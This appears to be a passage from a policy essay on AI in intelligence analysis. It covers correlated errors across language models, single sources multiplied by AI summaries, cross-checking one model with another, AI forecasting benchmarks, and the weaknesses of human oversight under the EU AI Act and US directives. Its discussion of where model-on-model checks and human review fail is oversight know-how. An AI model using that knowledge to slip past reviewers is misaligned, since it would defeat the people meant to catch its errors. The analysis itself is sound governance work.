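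The models in Kohli's panel, such as GPT-4o, are no longer the best available. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may overlap more. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked randomly among the three wrong options. On another set, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent by chance. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even those with different developers and designs.

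Random choice is a weak baseline, because test writers include wrong answers that look right, and people would often choose the same ones. In an October 2026 test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. At least one of the 15 answered correctly on 98.4 percent of the questions, but voting gave no way to identify which model was right.

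Kim and colleagues also simulated up to 20 employers ranking the same applicants for the same job, with each employer interviewing its top quarter. If 20 employers had ranked applicants at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants (0.75²⁰) would have received no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Some of them were presumably unsuited to the job, and 20 careful human recruiters might have rejected them too. But if 20 offices use similar models to choose which cables to read, a cable containing an important warning may go unread in most of them if one model ranks it low.

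### What everyone studies

AI could also lead institutions to study the same subjects. Hao and colleagues found that scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. As a group, however, they covered a narrower range of subjects. Hao and colleagues used software that places papers on similar subjects close together in a mathematical space, and found that samples of AI-assisted papers covered 4.63 percent less of that space than samples of other papers. Researchers who built on the AI-assisted papers also engaged with one another's work 22 percent less.

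Hao and colleagues attribute this to AI working best where data are plentiful, which draws people toward established problems. Analysts at an intelligence agency could similarly focus on countries with busy social media and good satellite coverage, and neglect a country with less data, like Tavora, until its banks close.

The narrowing is small. The study compares papers that used AI with papers that did not, and only 0.75 percent used it, so the comparison can't show that science as a whole has narrowed. Most of the AI-assisted papers used methods older than language models, although the early data on generative AI look similar.

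Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found the opposite effect for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. After its release, basic research on proteins that had lacked a known structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to research on proteins that already had one, though early drug development did not follow. An AI tool that translated every provincial newspaper in Tavora might similarly draw analysts to a neglected subject by giving them information they had lacked, whereas one that summarized the most-read cables would probably draw them away from such subjects.

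### One cable, thirteen documents

Models can also multiply a mistake that began with a person. Suppose that on Monday a cable relays one source's claim that Tavora's generals have discussed a coup. On Tuesday, three agencies' AI tools each summarize the cable in a daily item. On Wednesday, each tool searches the files, finds the cable and the three items, and writes an update. By Friday, after two more rounds, the files hold 13 documents about the coup, all based on that one source.

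Language models can make a single source look like several. If a human analyst copied a paragraph, the matching wording would show it, but a language model rewrites the paragraph each time. One version may refer to "military sources" and another to "recent reporting", and a tool that reads both can reasonably describe them as "multiple reports". This can happen without anyone lying, and each summary may be faithful to the documents it drew on. The agencies made Curveball look like several sources without language models.

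The usual format of a finished report makes this worse. The Cipher Brief's *After the Intelligence Cycle* observes that the document omits the biases an analyst weighed in each source and the rival explanations they considered, so the next reader or model receives the conclusion without them. The article argues that AI could fix this by recording each step of the work, giving the agency a searchable log instead of only a finished report.

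A simple version of that log would give each original source a serial number and keep that number in every summary. A tool could then show that 13 documents rely on one source. This would be easy to build for public material but harder for human sources, because an agency that protects its informants may not want others to know which reports came from the same person. Even if the serial number doesn't identify the informant, a long series of reports under one number might help someone guess who it is.

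### Using several models

The cheapest defense against shared errors seems to be a second model from a different company. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured how much this helps. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

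Suppose one model checks another's claims, and each accepts 20 percent of false ones. If their errors were independent, both would accept 4 percent of the false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept 9.8 percent. A checker from another model family that lowers the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2 percent. A checker with the original correlation but half the error rate reduces it to 6.3 percent, so in this example a more accurate checker helps more than one from a different family.

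The two correlations are averages from Gorbett and colleagues' study of 15 models with downloadable weights, one for pairs of models from the same family and one for pairs from different families. They obtained the models' verdicts by applying simple classifiers to the models' internal activity. With one kind of classifier, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another kind, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9 percent compared with 8.4 percent for same-family pairs. Individual pairs ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so an agency would do better to test particular pairs than to choose by company.

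Disagreement between models is still a good reason to call in a human reviewer. In Kohli's main experiment, the panel was right 90.9 percent of the time when it was unanimous and 63.1 percent when it was not. But the panel was split on about two thirds of the items, and a reviewer who looked only at those would miss every unanimous mistake.

Gorbett and colleagues suggest another check that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. An agency can ask each model about a claim and, separately, about its opposite. A model that accepts both "Tavora's army will mutiny by March" and "Tavora's army will not mutiny by March" must be wrong about one of them. If two models each accept both claims, they share an error, and the agency can tell before March. The check misses errors when a model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Better models contradict themselves less, so the check will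 probably catch a smaller share of their errors.

### Separate agencies, red teams and competing hypotheses

The United States already pays for some independent analysis by maintaining 18 intelligence agencies. A National Academies volume says that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence decided not to merge analysts into centers for each country or issue. The office thought that small specialist units, such as the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, gained insight and trust from working close to their own readers. Such units can also disagree usefully, as the Department of Energy did about Iraq's aluminum tubes. If every unit starts from the same model's draft, the government gets less disagreement from them while still paying to keep them separate.

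A red team is a group that an agency assigns to attack its own conclusions. It can help if its members have different knowledge or start from different assumptions. If they ask the model that produced the analysis for objections, they may get only those the analysis already accounted for. Skitka's pairs of students showed that a second reader is not necessarily independent either.

Analysis of competing hypotheses is the best-known structured technique in intelligence. The analyst lists all plausible explanations, marks whether each piece of evidence is consistent with each one, and favors the explanation with the least evidence against it. For the meeting of Tavora's generals, the result might look like this:

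| Evidence | Planning a coup | Arguing about pay | Routine meeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| The generals met on Sunday | Consistent | Consistent | Consistent |
| The meeting was not on the official calendar | Consistent | Consistent | Inconsistent |
| They met in a hotel full of journalists | Inconsistent | Consistent | Consistent |

The first row does not help choose between the explanations, though an analyst who already suspected a coup might have counted it as support. The second and third rows leave the argument about pay as the best explanation. The technique is attractive mainly because it makes people look for evidence that could prove them wrong.

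Experimenters have tested the technique only a few times and have not clearly shown that it makes analysts more accurate. Past cases suggest why it may not. The estimators who dismissed the idea of Soviet missiles in Cuba as inconsistent with past behavior would also have marked it as inconsistent in a table. In 2002, analysts who thought Iraq was hiding its weapons could treat a lack of evidence as a sign of successful hiding. The technique has trouble eliminating an explanation that includes deception, because such an explanation is consistent with nearly any evidence.

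The table also counts each row as a separate piece of evidence. If the second and third rows came from the same source, the analyst has only one piece of evidence, and it may be false. If every agency asks the same model to list the explanations and fill in the cells, the agencies will produce matching tables, with the same explanation missing from all of them. Although the technique doesn't make an analyst's judgment independent of anyone else's, it is still worth using because it organizes that judgment so that a colleague can see exactly which mark to dispute.

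### Leaving some analysts out

An agency can get independence more directly by keeping some analysts away from the AI draft until they have written down their own estimates. Return to the ten analysts who estimate Tavora's reserves, and suppose that AI raises the correlation between those who use it to 0.6. If all ten use it, the variance of their average is 0.64σ². If three work without it, and their errors are unrelated to anyone else's, the variance of the average is

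(10 + 7 × 6 × 0.6)σ² / 100 ≈ 0.35σ²

Complete independence is unrealistic. If the three analysts' errors have a correlation of 0.2 with one another's and with everyone else's, the variance is about 0.45σ², which is still a large improvement in exchange for three slower estimates. The three also keep practicing how to read cables and form judgments, and the agency could rotate the role so that everyone gets some practice.

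These figures assume that AI makes nobody more accurate, which understates its benefit. If the errors of ten analysts without AI have a correlation of 0.2, the variance of their average is 0.28σ². If AI raises the correlation to 0.6, the average is as accurate as before only if each analyst's variance falls to 0.28/0.64, or about 44 percent, of what it was, which means shrinking the typical error by about a third. If AI improves their estimates by more than that, the agencies are better off using it despite the shared errors.

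## Can AI improve long-range estimates?

Nobody has shown that AI can improve judgments about events two years away by enough to outweigh an increase in shared errors, but the possibility is worth taking seriously. AI could draft an estimate for every country, revise it whenever a relevant cable arrived, and record how accurate each version proved. If it also took over routine reporting, analysts would have time for long-range questions again.

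### Proposals for a different kind of estimate

The most ambitious plan is in *Emergent Intelligence* (Grunspan, Smith and VanderVeen, 2025), published in the CIA's journal in December 2025. Teams of officers and AI systems would collect, analyze and distribute information simultaneously instead of in sequence. AI would first automate repetitive tasks while officers checked its output, then help officers develop hypotheses and plan for different scenarios. In the final phase, AI would monitor world events and help devise strategy, while people concentrated on oversight, strategic thinking and final decisions.

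The article offers no test results. It also mixes prediction with influence, because the teams would try to shape what adversaries do. Suppose the CIA quietly persuades Tavora's neighbor to lend it money, and the government survives. The 65 percent forecast of a collapse then looks wrong, although it may have prompted the CIA to act. To learn from such forecasts, an agency would have to record its own interventions beside them.

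*Software-Defined Intelligence*, a September 2026 article by Schlickenmaier, a former senior CIA analyst, also calls for radical change and warns that the agencies could otherwise become obsolete. Its argument starts from the pressure to meet customers' demands. Those demands pulled analysts toward daily reporting, so software that meets them faster won't produce better estimates unless someone is asking for estimates.

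The Cipher Brief's article on recording each step of an analysis makes the more modest claim that doing so would let an agency measure its accuracy and trace a mistake to the assumption that caused it. Analysts would record judgments as they formed them, such as how far to trust a source. Software would keep the resulting forecast up to date and score it once the outcome was clear. The proposal comes from practitioners who build such systems, and they concede that recording judgments does not in itself make analysts more accurate. It would still be a large improvement for organizations that mostly don't score their forecasts at all.

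### AI against expert forecasters

Forecasting is the part of an estimate that outsiders can score most easily, and AI has improved at it quickly. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. In October 2025 the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported a Brier score of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for the superforecasters (lower is better). It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

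It happened slightly sooner. By July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with the superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Half of the overall score comes from questions about data series such as stock prices, and AI had matched the superforecasters on these in May. The other half comes from questions on public forecasting platforms, which more often concern one-off events. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median on these as well.

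The superforecasters in this comparison made their predictions in 2024, so the institute uses a statistical adjustment to compare them with systems that answered different questions later. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to this fixed baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a commercial interest in the result, but the institute itself admits that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The superforecasters could probably have done better, since, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, they answered many questions under severe time limits and did not work in teams.

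Some AI systems may also have copied the market's forecasts. Participants could see the current market forecast for many questions, and GPT-4.5 submitted exactly that number for 26 of 122. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined 527 forecasters on ForecastBench and found none that demonstrably beat the market forecast it was given. A Cassi system and the superforecasters' median came closest. AI and people may therefore perform similarly on these questions partly because neither can improve much on the market. An agency has no market forecast to start from when it asks whether Tavora's generals will mutiny, and even if a market existed, the public could not trade on the agency's secrets.

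The forecasting website Metaculus runs a cleaner comparison. It pits a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs, or bots, against ten professional forecasters on the same questions, and hides the professionals' answers from the bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

where both probabilities are for what actually happened. A score of zero means the teams did equally well. The last column of the table translates each season's average score into a single yes-or-no question.

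| Season | Bots' average score | Bots' probability for the actual outcome if the professionals gave it 70% |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | 63% |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | 64% |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | 59% |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 | 57% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 70% |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on December 1, gives the latest figure, and the remaining gap between professionals and bots is far too small to distinguish from chance. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot, down from nine in the spring. Using more bots did not help, since a team of all 274 scored −12.08. An agency would therefore do better to consult a few good systems than to poll every one it can find.

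AI agents also held five of the top ten places in Metaculus's main public tournament in August 2026, according to *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026). A year earlier, de Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions.

### How far ahead the questions look

Hardly any of these results concern events years away. The spring tournament started in January, and all 297 of its questions had answers by May 2026. Typical questions asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter and whether OpenAI would file for a stock market listing by mid-March. ForecastBench includes questions about events up to ten years ahead, but as Good Judgment pointed out in the spring, most of the questions answered so far had the shortest horizons.

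Waiting will only partly solve this. The Cassi system that Dominus examined has the date May 10, 2026 in its name, so by August it could have a record only on questions up to three months ahead. Its two-year forecasts will come due in 2028, when any agency using it will probably have replaced it. An agency can therefore never have a two-year record for the newest model, but it can learn whether earlier models' skill lasted over longer periods.

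Researchers have tried to avoid the wait by asking models about events that have already happened. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that several papers claiming AI had beaten superforecasters relied on such tests. But a model may have learned the answer in training, or may find it in a search result updated later. A fair test of two-year forecasts made in 2024 would need a model with no information from after 2024, which would not be the model the agency wants to use.

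Detecting a small gap also takes many questions. In the spring tournament, the 95 percent confidence interval for the bots' score ran from −4.87 to 2.37 over 99 questions. With that much variation, Metaculus would have needed about 800 questions to distinguish a gap of 1.25 points from zero. An office that made 50 two-year forecasts a year would take 16 years to make 800, plus two more for the last ones to come due. It could detect a larger difference between AI and its analysts much sooner.

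The financial evidence is also about the near future. *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street* (Roberts, 2026), a test for Fortune, found that the startup's AI beat analysts' estimates of quarterly earnings 40 times out of 50. That is less impressive than it sounds, because companies often steer analysts toward estimates they can exceed, so a forecaster who just went a little higher than Wall Street would win well over half the time. EconoTimes' *Czech central bank AI matches economists in GDP forecasts* (2026) describes a model whose average error for quarterly economic output was 0.22 percentage points, compared with 0.21 for the bank's economists.

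Some of AI's skill at three-month forecasts should carry over to two-year forecasts. A good forecaster at either range looks up how often similar governments have fallen, weighs the particulars and avoids overconfidence, and AI systems evidently do these things well. But the records of political experts and stock analysts show that short-range accuracy doesn't guarantee long-range accuracy. A strong short-range record is therefore a reason to try AI on two-year estimates, but institutions would still need to check them.

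### What would happen if

A useful estimate also shows how the outcome depends on events and decisions. The Tavora estimate puts the chance of collapse at 65 percent, or 40 percent if a neighbor lends the government money. An official deciding whether to press for the loan cares mostly about the difference between those two figures.

Answering such questions is a separate skill. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems on conditional forecasts about a year earlier and found that they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander consulted in November 2026 thought AI was still behind top superforecasters at conditional forecasting and expected gradual improvement.

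Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead an official. Suppose the neighbor wants its money back, so it is much more willing to lend when Tavora's army is loyal. The army is loyal in 80 percent of futures with a loan but only 20 percent of those without one.

| | Government falls with a loan | Government falls without a loan |
|---|---|---|
| Army loyal | 35% | 45% |
| Army restless | 60% | 70% |
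| Overall | 40% | 65% |

The overall figures are weighted averages of the rows, 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 60 = 40 percent with a loan and 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 70 = 65 percent without one. The loan itself accounts for only 10 points of the 25-point difference, whatever the army's mood. The other 15 points arise because loans tend to go to governments that were safer anyway. If Washington pushed the neighbor into lending where it otherwise would not have, the chance of collapse would fall from 65 to 55 percent, and an official who expected 40 percent would have given up too much to get the loan.

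AI has an advantage here if it can do the basic task. Ten yes-or-no factors, such as the army's loyalty and the level of foreign reserves, combine in 1,024 ways. No team of people would forecast every combination, but a capable AI would be limited mainly by cost. Alexander mentions at least one company that tries something similar, but no study shows how well it works. The institute plans to test the approach in a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This would provide evidence that history does not, because events in Tavora cannot be rerun.

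Somebody also has to decide which forecasting questions to ask. In Good Judgment's trials, AI wrote questions that relied on data that did not exist, left it unclear what would count as an answer, or missed the political context that made the subject important to a decision-maker. This is a serious weakness for warning, because even if an AI answers every question well, the agency could be as exposed as before if nobody asks about the generals. AI could still help by proposing hundreds of questions for an analyst to choose from, since bad ones are easy to discard.

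### Hard problems that AI can check

AI can do work that is deep by any ordinary standard, as well as quick work. Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* that OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. Three months earlier, *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* had asserted that AI cannot think, and supported this partly by noting that a language model, if asked, will explain that it cannot generate new knowledge, but a model's description of itself is not good evidence of what it can do.

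AI is also good at deciding what to investigate. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) gave Claude Opus 5.5 eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed experiments, a separate coding agent ran them, and the model drew conclusions. It was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts. This result is more relevant to intelligence analysis than the mathematics is, because choosing a promising line of inquiry is close to what senior analysts do.

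But the experiments in *TasteVal* produced results that the model could use to choose its next step, and a proof checker can reject a bad proof as often as necessary. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. Most of the work in a two-year estimate is open-ended. The Tavora estimate can be checked against only one outcome, two years later, and even that outcome is ambiguous. If the estimate gave the government a 65 percent chance of falling and the government survives, the estimate was not necessarily wrong. The outcome also will not show whether the analysts chose the right question or overlooked a better explanation.

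Parts of an estimate can be turned into questions with verifiable answers, however. An AI can check whether a source's dates agree with flight records, or whether Tavora's published budget can cover the army's payroll. It can search twenty years of cables for the last time the generals held an unscheduled meeting. People used to skip much of this work because it took too long, and the additional facts would help even an analyst who did all the forecasting without AI. The experiment with German soldiers is consistent with this, since AI helped them mainly on factual questions.

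Irwin (2026), in *AI economic research is getting really good*, thinks AI can now do much of economists' work very well. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist and former White House adviser, would choose AI over 20 human analysts for analytic work at the Council of Economic Advisers, according to a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *人工智慧加速經濟學研究 哈佛學者弗曼*. Furman finds AI less original than the best researchers and better suited to routine analysis, but adds that more and more work counts as routine. An agency that permanently reserved all estimates for people would be assuming that this trend will stop.

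In the summer of 2026, according to Alexander, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. Navier–Stokes is one of those problems. The human and AI forecasters made the same mistake about a sudden break from the past. One miss proves little, because events with a 5 percent chance do happen, but Alexander says such forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year.

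### Keeping an estimate up to date

An estimate can go out of date even when nothing happens. Tavora's government had a 65 percent chance of falling within 24 months and therefore a 35 percent chance of surviving. If the danger were the same every month, the chance of a fall in the remaining m months would be

1 − 0.35^(m/24)

If the risk of collapse is constant over time, the estimate falls from 65 percent to 41 percent after a quiet year and 23 percent after 18 quiet months. But the estimate was based on the expectation that the army would go unpaid in the second winter. If so, most of the danger still lies ahead after a year, and the figure should have barely moved. A reader who finds "65 percent" in a year-old document can't choose between 41 and 65 without knowing the reasoning. Software that stored the reasoning with the number could make the adjustment and explain it.

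The reasoning behind a long-range estimate can also be tested before the outcome is known. If an analyst expects shrinking reserves to bring down the government, then reserves should be visibly lower in six months, and the finance ministry should be delaying other payments before it delays the army's. The analyst can put probabilities on these steps and learn within the year whether the argument is holding up. This partly solves the problem of slow feedback, though it can't reveal a danger outside the argument, such as a coup by generals who have been paid on time.

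An agency can also test how much an AI forecast depends on one source by running the model again without it, which is impossible with an analyst who has already read the source. The Cipher Brief's article warns that a model's explanation of its reasoning is not a reliable record of how it reached its conclusion. But if the forecast for Tavora falls from 65 to 45 percent without one informant's reports, those reports account for 20 points, whatever explanation the model gives. In 2002, such a test might have shown how little evidence supported the claim about Iraq's mobile laboratories without Curveball's reports, if the files had marked which reports were his.

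A scoring system has to record dates carefully. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) is an example of a basic public record. It shows forecasts by experts, a crowd and three AI companies side by side, includes the AI systems' reasons, and keeps questions visible after they resolve. One company made its forecasts on June 16, while the experts had until July 27, so a fair comparison of their scores will have to account for the experts having up to six more weeks of news.

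Continuous updating could also turn the estimate into another daily report. The Cipher Brief's article compares the analyst to a trader who adjusts positions all day, and proposes letting customers query the latest judgment at any time. Suppose the figure for Tavora moves from 61 to 63 percent overnight. An official asks why, and an analyst spends the morning tracing the change, which may have happened only because the model counted the same article twice. The agency could prevent much of this by updating the number privately and alerting readers only when it crosses a threshold or when an expected step fails to happen. The tournaments do not show how well AI would handle continuous updating, because Metaculus does not require bots to update their forecasts in its main series.

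### Where the saved hours go

AI could improve estimates by giving analysts time to write them, even if it never wrote a good one itself. According to The Cipher Brief's article, analysts would use that time to define questions and examine sources. Grunspan and colleagues also expect people to do more strategic thinking, but only as the last step in their plan. Officers first have to verify AI's output, learn data science and become skilled at managing the tools, which takes up some of the same working hours.

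The agencies do not appear to have published time records that would show what happens in practice, and evidence from other work is mixed. The stock analysts who adopted an AI platform in *Generative AI for Analysts* wrote broader reports, which suggests that some of their time or attention went into research. But AI Forecast Ledger's news digest, *The Wire* (2026), quoted Ars Technica in October on how human review was absorbing the gains from AI coding. That is thin evidence about a different job. Still, programmers can run their code to see whether it works, while an analyst checking a paragraph about Tavora's generals has no such test, so checking could take up even more of the time saved.

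Suppose an analyst writes ten short items a week at two hours each. AI cuts the drafting to half an hour, and a proper check takes another half hour. The ten items now take 10 hours instead of 20, which frees 10 hours for long-range work. If the office responds by asking for 20 items, the saving is gone. In general, an office can increase its output without taking time from long-range work only up to

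old time per item ÷ (new drafting time + checking time) = 2 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5) = 2 times

Drafting has become four times as fast, but the office can complete only twice as many items as before. If checking takes an hour, it can complete only a third more than before. A manager who looks at drafting speed alone will set the target too high, and analysts will then have to cut either the checking or the research.

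The hours also have to come in long, uninterrupted blocks. Twenty half-hour gaps between items add up to 10 hours, as do a free Thursday and a short Friday, but analysts don't reconstruct the politics of Tavora's officer corps half an hour at a time. Johnston's interviewee who did "real analysis" after work probably lacked uninterrupted time as much as total time.

Saved time is therefore most likely to reach long-range work if managers cap the number of short items, or the hours spent on them, before the tools arrive. Otherwise readers will get used to the extra items, and someone will have to take them away. Managers would also need to schedule whole days for research and protect them when the country is in the news, which is when earlier arrangements failed. The estimate also needs a reader who will notice if it is late, such as a planner who must decide by March whether to renew the lease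 on the naval base. If an agency does none of this, its analysts will probably spend the saved hours on more daily items, because people keep asking for them.

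## What this means for human oversight of AI-driven decisions

Officials usually answer worries about AI by promising that a person will make the final decision, but this does little unless the person could realistically decide otherwise. Human oversight is both the duty and the practical ability to understand, check, reject or stop what an AI system recommends or does. To have that ability, an overseer needs time to examine the recommendation, enough competence to recognize a bad one, and information that the AI did not supply, because a draft can match its own citations perfectly and still be wrong. The overseer also needs the authority to refuse, which means little if refusing would damage their career.

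"The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, told lawmakers at the congressional hearing on military AI in September 2026, according to Oliverio. The person who makes the final decision may lack enough information, enough time, or a way to challenge the system.

### One recommendation, four approvals

Suppose the American embassy in Tavora has to decide by morning whether to send its employees' families home. At 9 p.m. an AI system reads the day's cables and drafts a recommendation that the families stay, because it predicts that the protests will remain small. It cites three cables and describes each accurately.

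The analyst on duty has several hours to examine the draft but has covered Tavora for only a month. The draft assumes the army will keep order. A more experienced analyst would remember that the soldiers' pay has been late since spring, but this one corrects a date and passes the draft on.

The editor has followed Tavora for twelve years and would probably have spotted the assumption in a careful reading. But the editor has 40 other items to clear before midnight and can give this one only four minutes, which is enough to confirm that the cables match the draft.

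A second agency has to agree. Its analyst knows the country and has two hours, but works from the same three cables, which describe calm streets. Officers at the naval base have watched Tavoran soldiers sell fuel from army trucks all week. Nobody has put this in a cable, so neither the AI nor the analyst knows about it.

The deputy ambassador does know about the fuel, having heard about it at dinner, and doubts the recommendation but approves it anyway. Approval takes one click, while rejecting it would mean writing to Washington before 6 a.m. to explain why two agencies are wrong.

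The file now shows four human approvals. All four people had most of what they needed, but an overseer needs everything at once. As a rough model, take the chance that a reviewer has each of the four and multiply them. If the chance is 90 percent each for time, competence and authority but only 20 percent for independent information, the result is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 ≈ 15 percent

Doubling the chance that a reviewer has independent information would double the result to 29 percent, while guaranteeing enough time would raise it only to 16 percent. An agency should therefore find out what its reviewers lack most before it spends money on them, since more training, for example, would not have helped the editor.

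### Europe's rule on automation bias

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These systems include many that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a public benefit. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The article also names automation bias as something overseers must be able to stay aware of. Article 26 requires organizations that use such a system to choose overseers with the necessary "competence, training and authority" and to support them.

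These articles cover competence and authority, but they do not set a minimum time for each case or require that the overseer see evidence from outside the system. A court might eventually decide that oversight without these is not "effective", but an office that gives its staff three minutes per case could argue that it complies.

Awareness of automation bias is also only a partial safeguard, since Skitka's lesson on it did not reduce errors of omission. Article 14 is stricter about systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. With some exceptions, two qualified people must separately confirm a match from these systems before anyone acts on it. The separation matters because working in pairs did not help Skitka's students.

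The rule is not yet in effect. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on August 2, 2026, but amendments that took effect in July delayed them to December 2, 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The other main group, in Annex I, covers AI in products that already have safety rules, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives its start date as August 2028. The law firm Kennedys, in *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, listed human oversight among the duties that the original proposal would delay.

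Article 14 also won't apply to most of the work this question began with, because the AI Act exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. The Act will apply to a benefits office, but not to an intelligence service writing about Tavora.

### What American analysts have to do

Intelligence Community Directive 203, which came out of the reforms that followed the mistaken estimate on Iraq, sets standards for finished analysis in all US intelligence agencies. *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* (McMahon, 2024) lists its five general standards, which include objectivity and timeliness, and nine more on method. Analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They must also make accurate judgments, but few agencies can show that their analysts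 do, because most do not score their forecasts.

McMahon, a senior analyst in the US government, points out that the directive does not explicitly address the role of technology. He wants ODNI to amend it so that a human analyst is clearly responsible for any analysis that AI helps produce.

McMahon also works out what an AI tool would have to do to meet two of the standards. In one example, a surveillance team watches a suspected spy drive through red lights, go the wrong way down a one-way street and stop at the roadside. A tool that summarizes this as "drove evasively" has replaced the observations with an interpretation. To meet one standard, it would have to report what the team saw, give its interpretation separately and cite a source on what evasive driving looks like. To meet the other, it would have to revise its conclusion if a later report showed that someone else had been driving.

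This standard helps overseers as much as authors. A reviewer who reads about the red lights may wonder whether the driver was drunk, an objection they would have no basis to raise if the analysis said only that the driver "drove evasively."

The newer directive, ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps staff accountable for any analysis they derive from AI and requires that they be able to "review, challenge, and reject or replace" its findings when appropriate. Agencies must audit their AI periodically. They must also tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, perhaps with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Finally, they must keep AI outputs traceable to their inputs as far as practicable, which could reveal that a dozen reports all depend on one cable.

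ICD 505 therefore gives analysts formal authority and requires agencies to train them. But its rules on staff set no minimum review time, and an analyst can comply without looking at anything the AI did not cite. Most of the directive also does not apply to free public AI tools that an agency uses unmodified and on the same terms as everyone else. The Cipher Brief's opinion piece on tradecraft argues that the directive closes only part of the gap. It recommends that analysts also record the data that went into the AI, their prompts and their reasons for choosing a particular model.

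The status of ICD 505's risk rules is now uncertain because they incorporate restrictions and minimum practices from NSM-25, a Biden administration memorandum. President Trump rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance on June 5, 2026, in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). The new memorandum calls for a replacement policy on governing AI within 90 days and directs agencies to bring their own rules into line. ICD 505's duties to label AI's work and to let staff reject it do not depend on NSM-25, so they presumably remain in force until ODNI changes them.

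Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting governance first to putting speed of adoption first. That is a fair reading of the priorities, since NSPM-11 blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and orders agencies to give staff the most advanced models without delay. But the memorandum also calls for common testing methods and a training curriculum, and it keeps commanders and agency heads accountable at every level. Training should make overseers more competent. Accountability is less useful when officials lack time to review the analysis, and no agency head can read a thousand AI-assisted reports a day.

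### Human judgment over the use of force

The Department of Defense's main rule on autonomous weapons, *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Human Rights Watch (2023) criticized the directive for leaving open what level is appropriate and who decides.

Requiring an "appropriate" level of human judgment allows for different kinds of decisions. A ship's defensive gun may have to fire at an incoming missile within seconds, while planners may have weeks to consider a building as a target, and one fixed rule would not suit both. But the same flexibility lets a military reduce human judgment as it makes decisions faster and still call the level appropriate.

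The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon, as an article in War on the Rocks points out. The article also objects to the phrase "human in the loop" because it suggests continuous supervision, which even conventional weapons do not have. For example, nobody can call back an unguided shell after firing it. In this view, the important human judgment comes earlier, when someone authorizes the weapon's use.

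Moving the judgment earlier can give the overseer more time, but the information they act on may be out of date by the time the weapon fires. If old data explains the attack on the school in Minab, that attack shows how serious the consequences can be.

Another difficulty is that software can influence an attack without being a weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), the directive defines its categories mainly by the human operator's role in selecting targets. When software proposes targets to a person, the person formally keeps that role, even if they approve nearly every proposal. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole chain of software from detection to attack as a weapon system, which would require a new definition.

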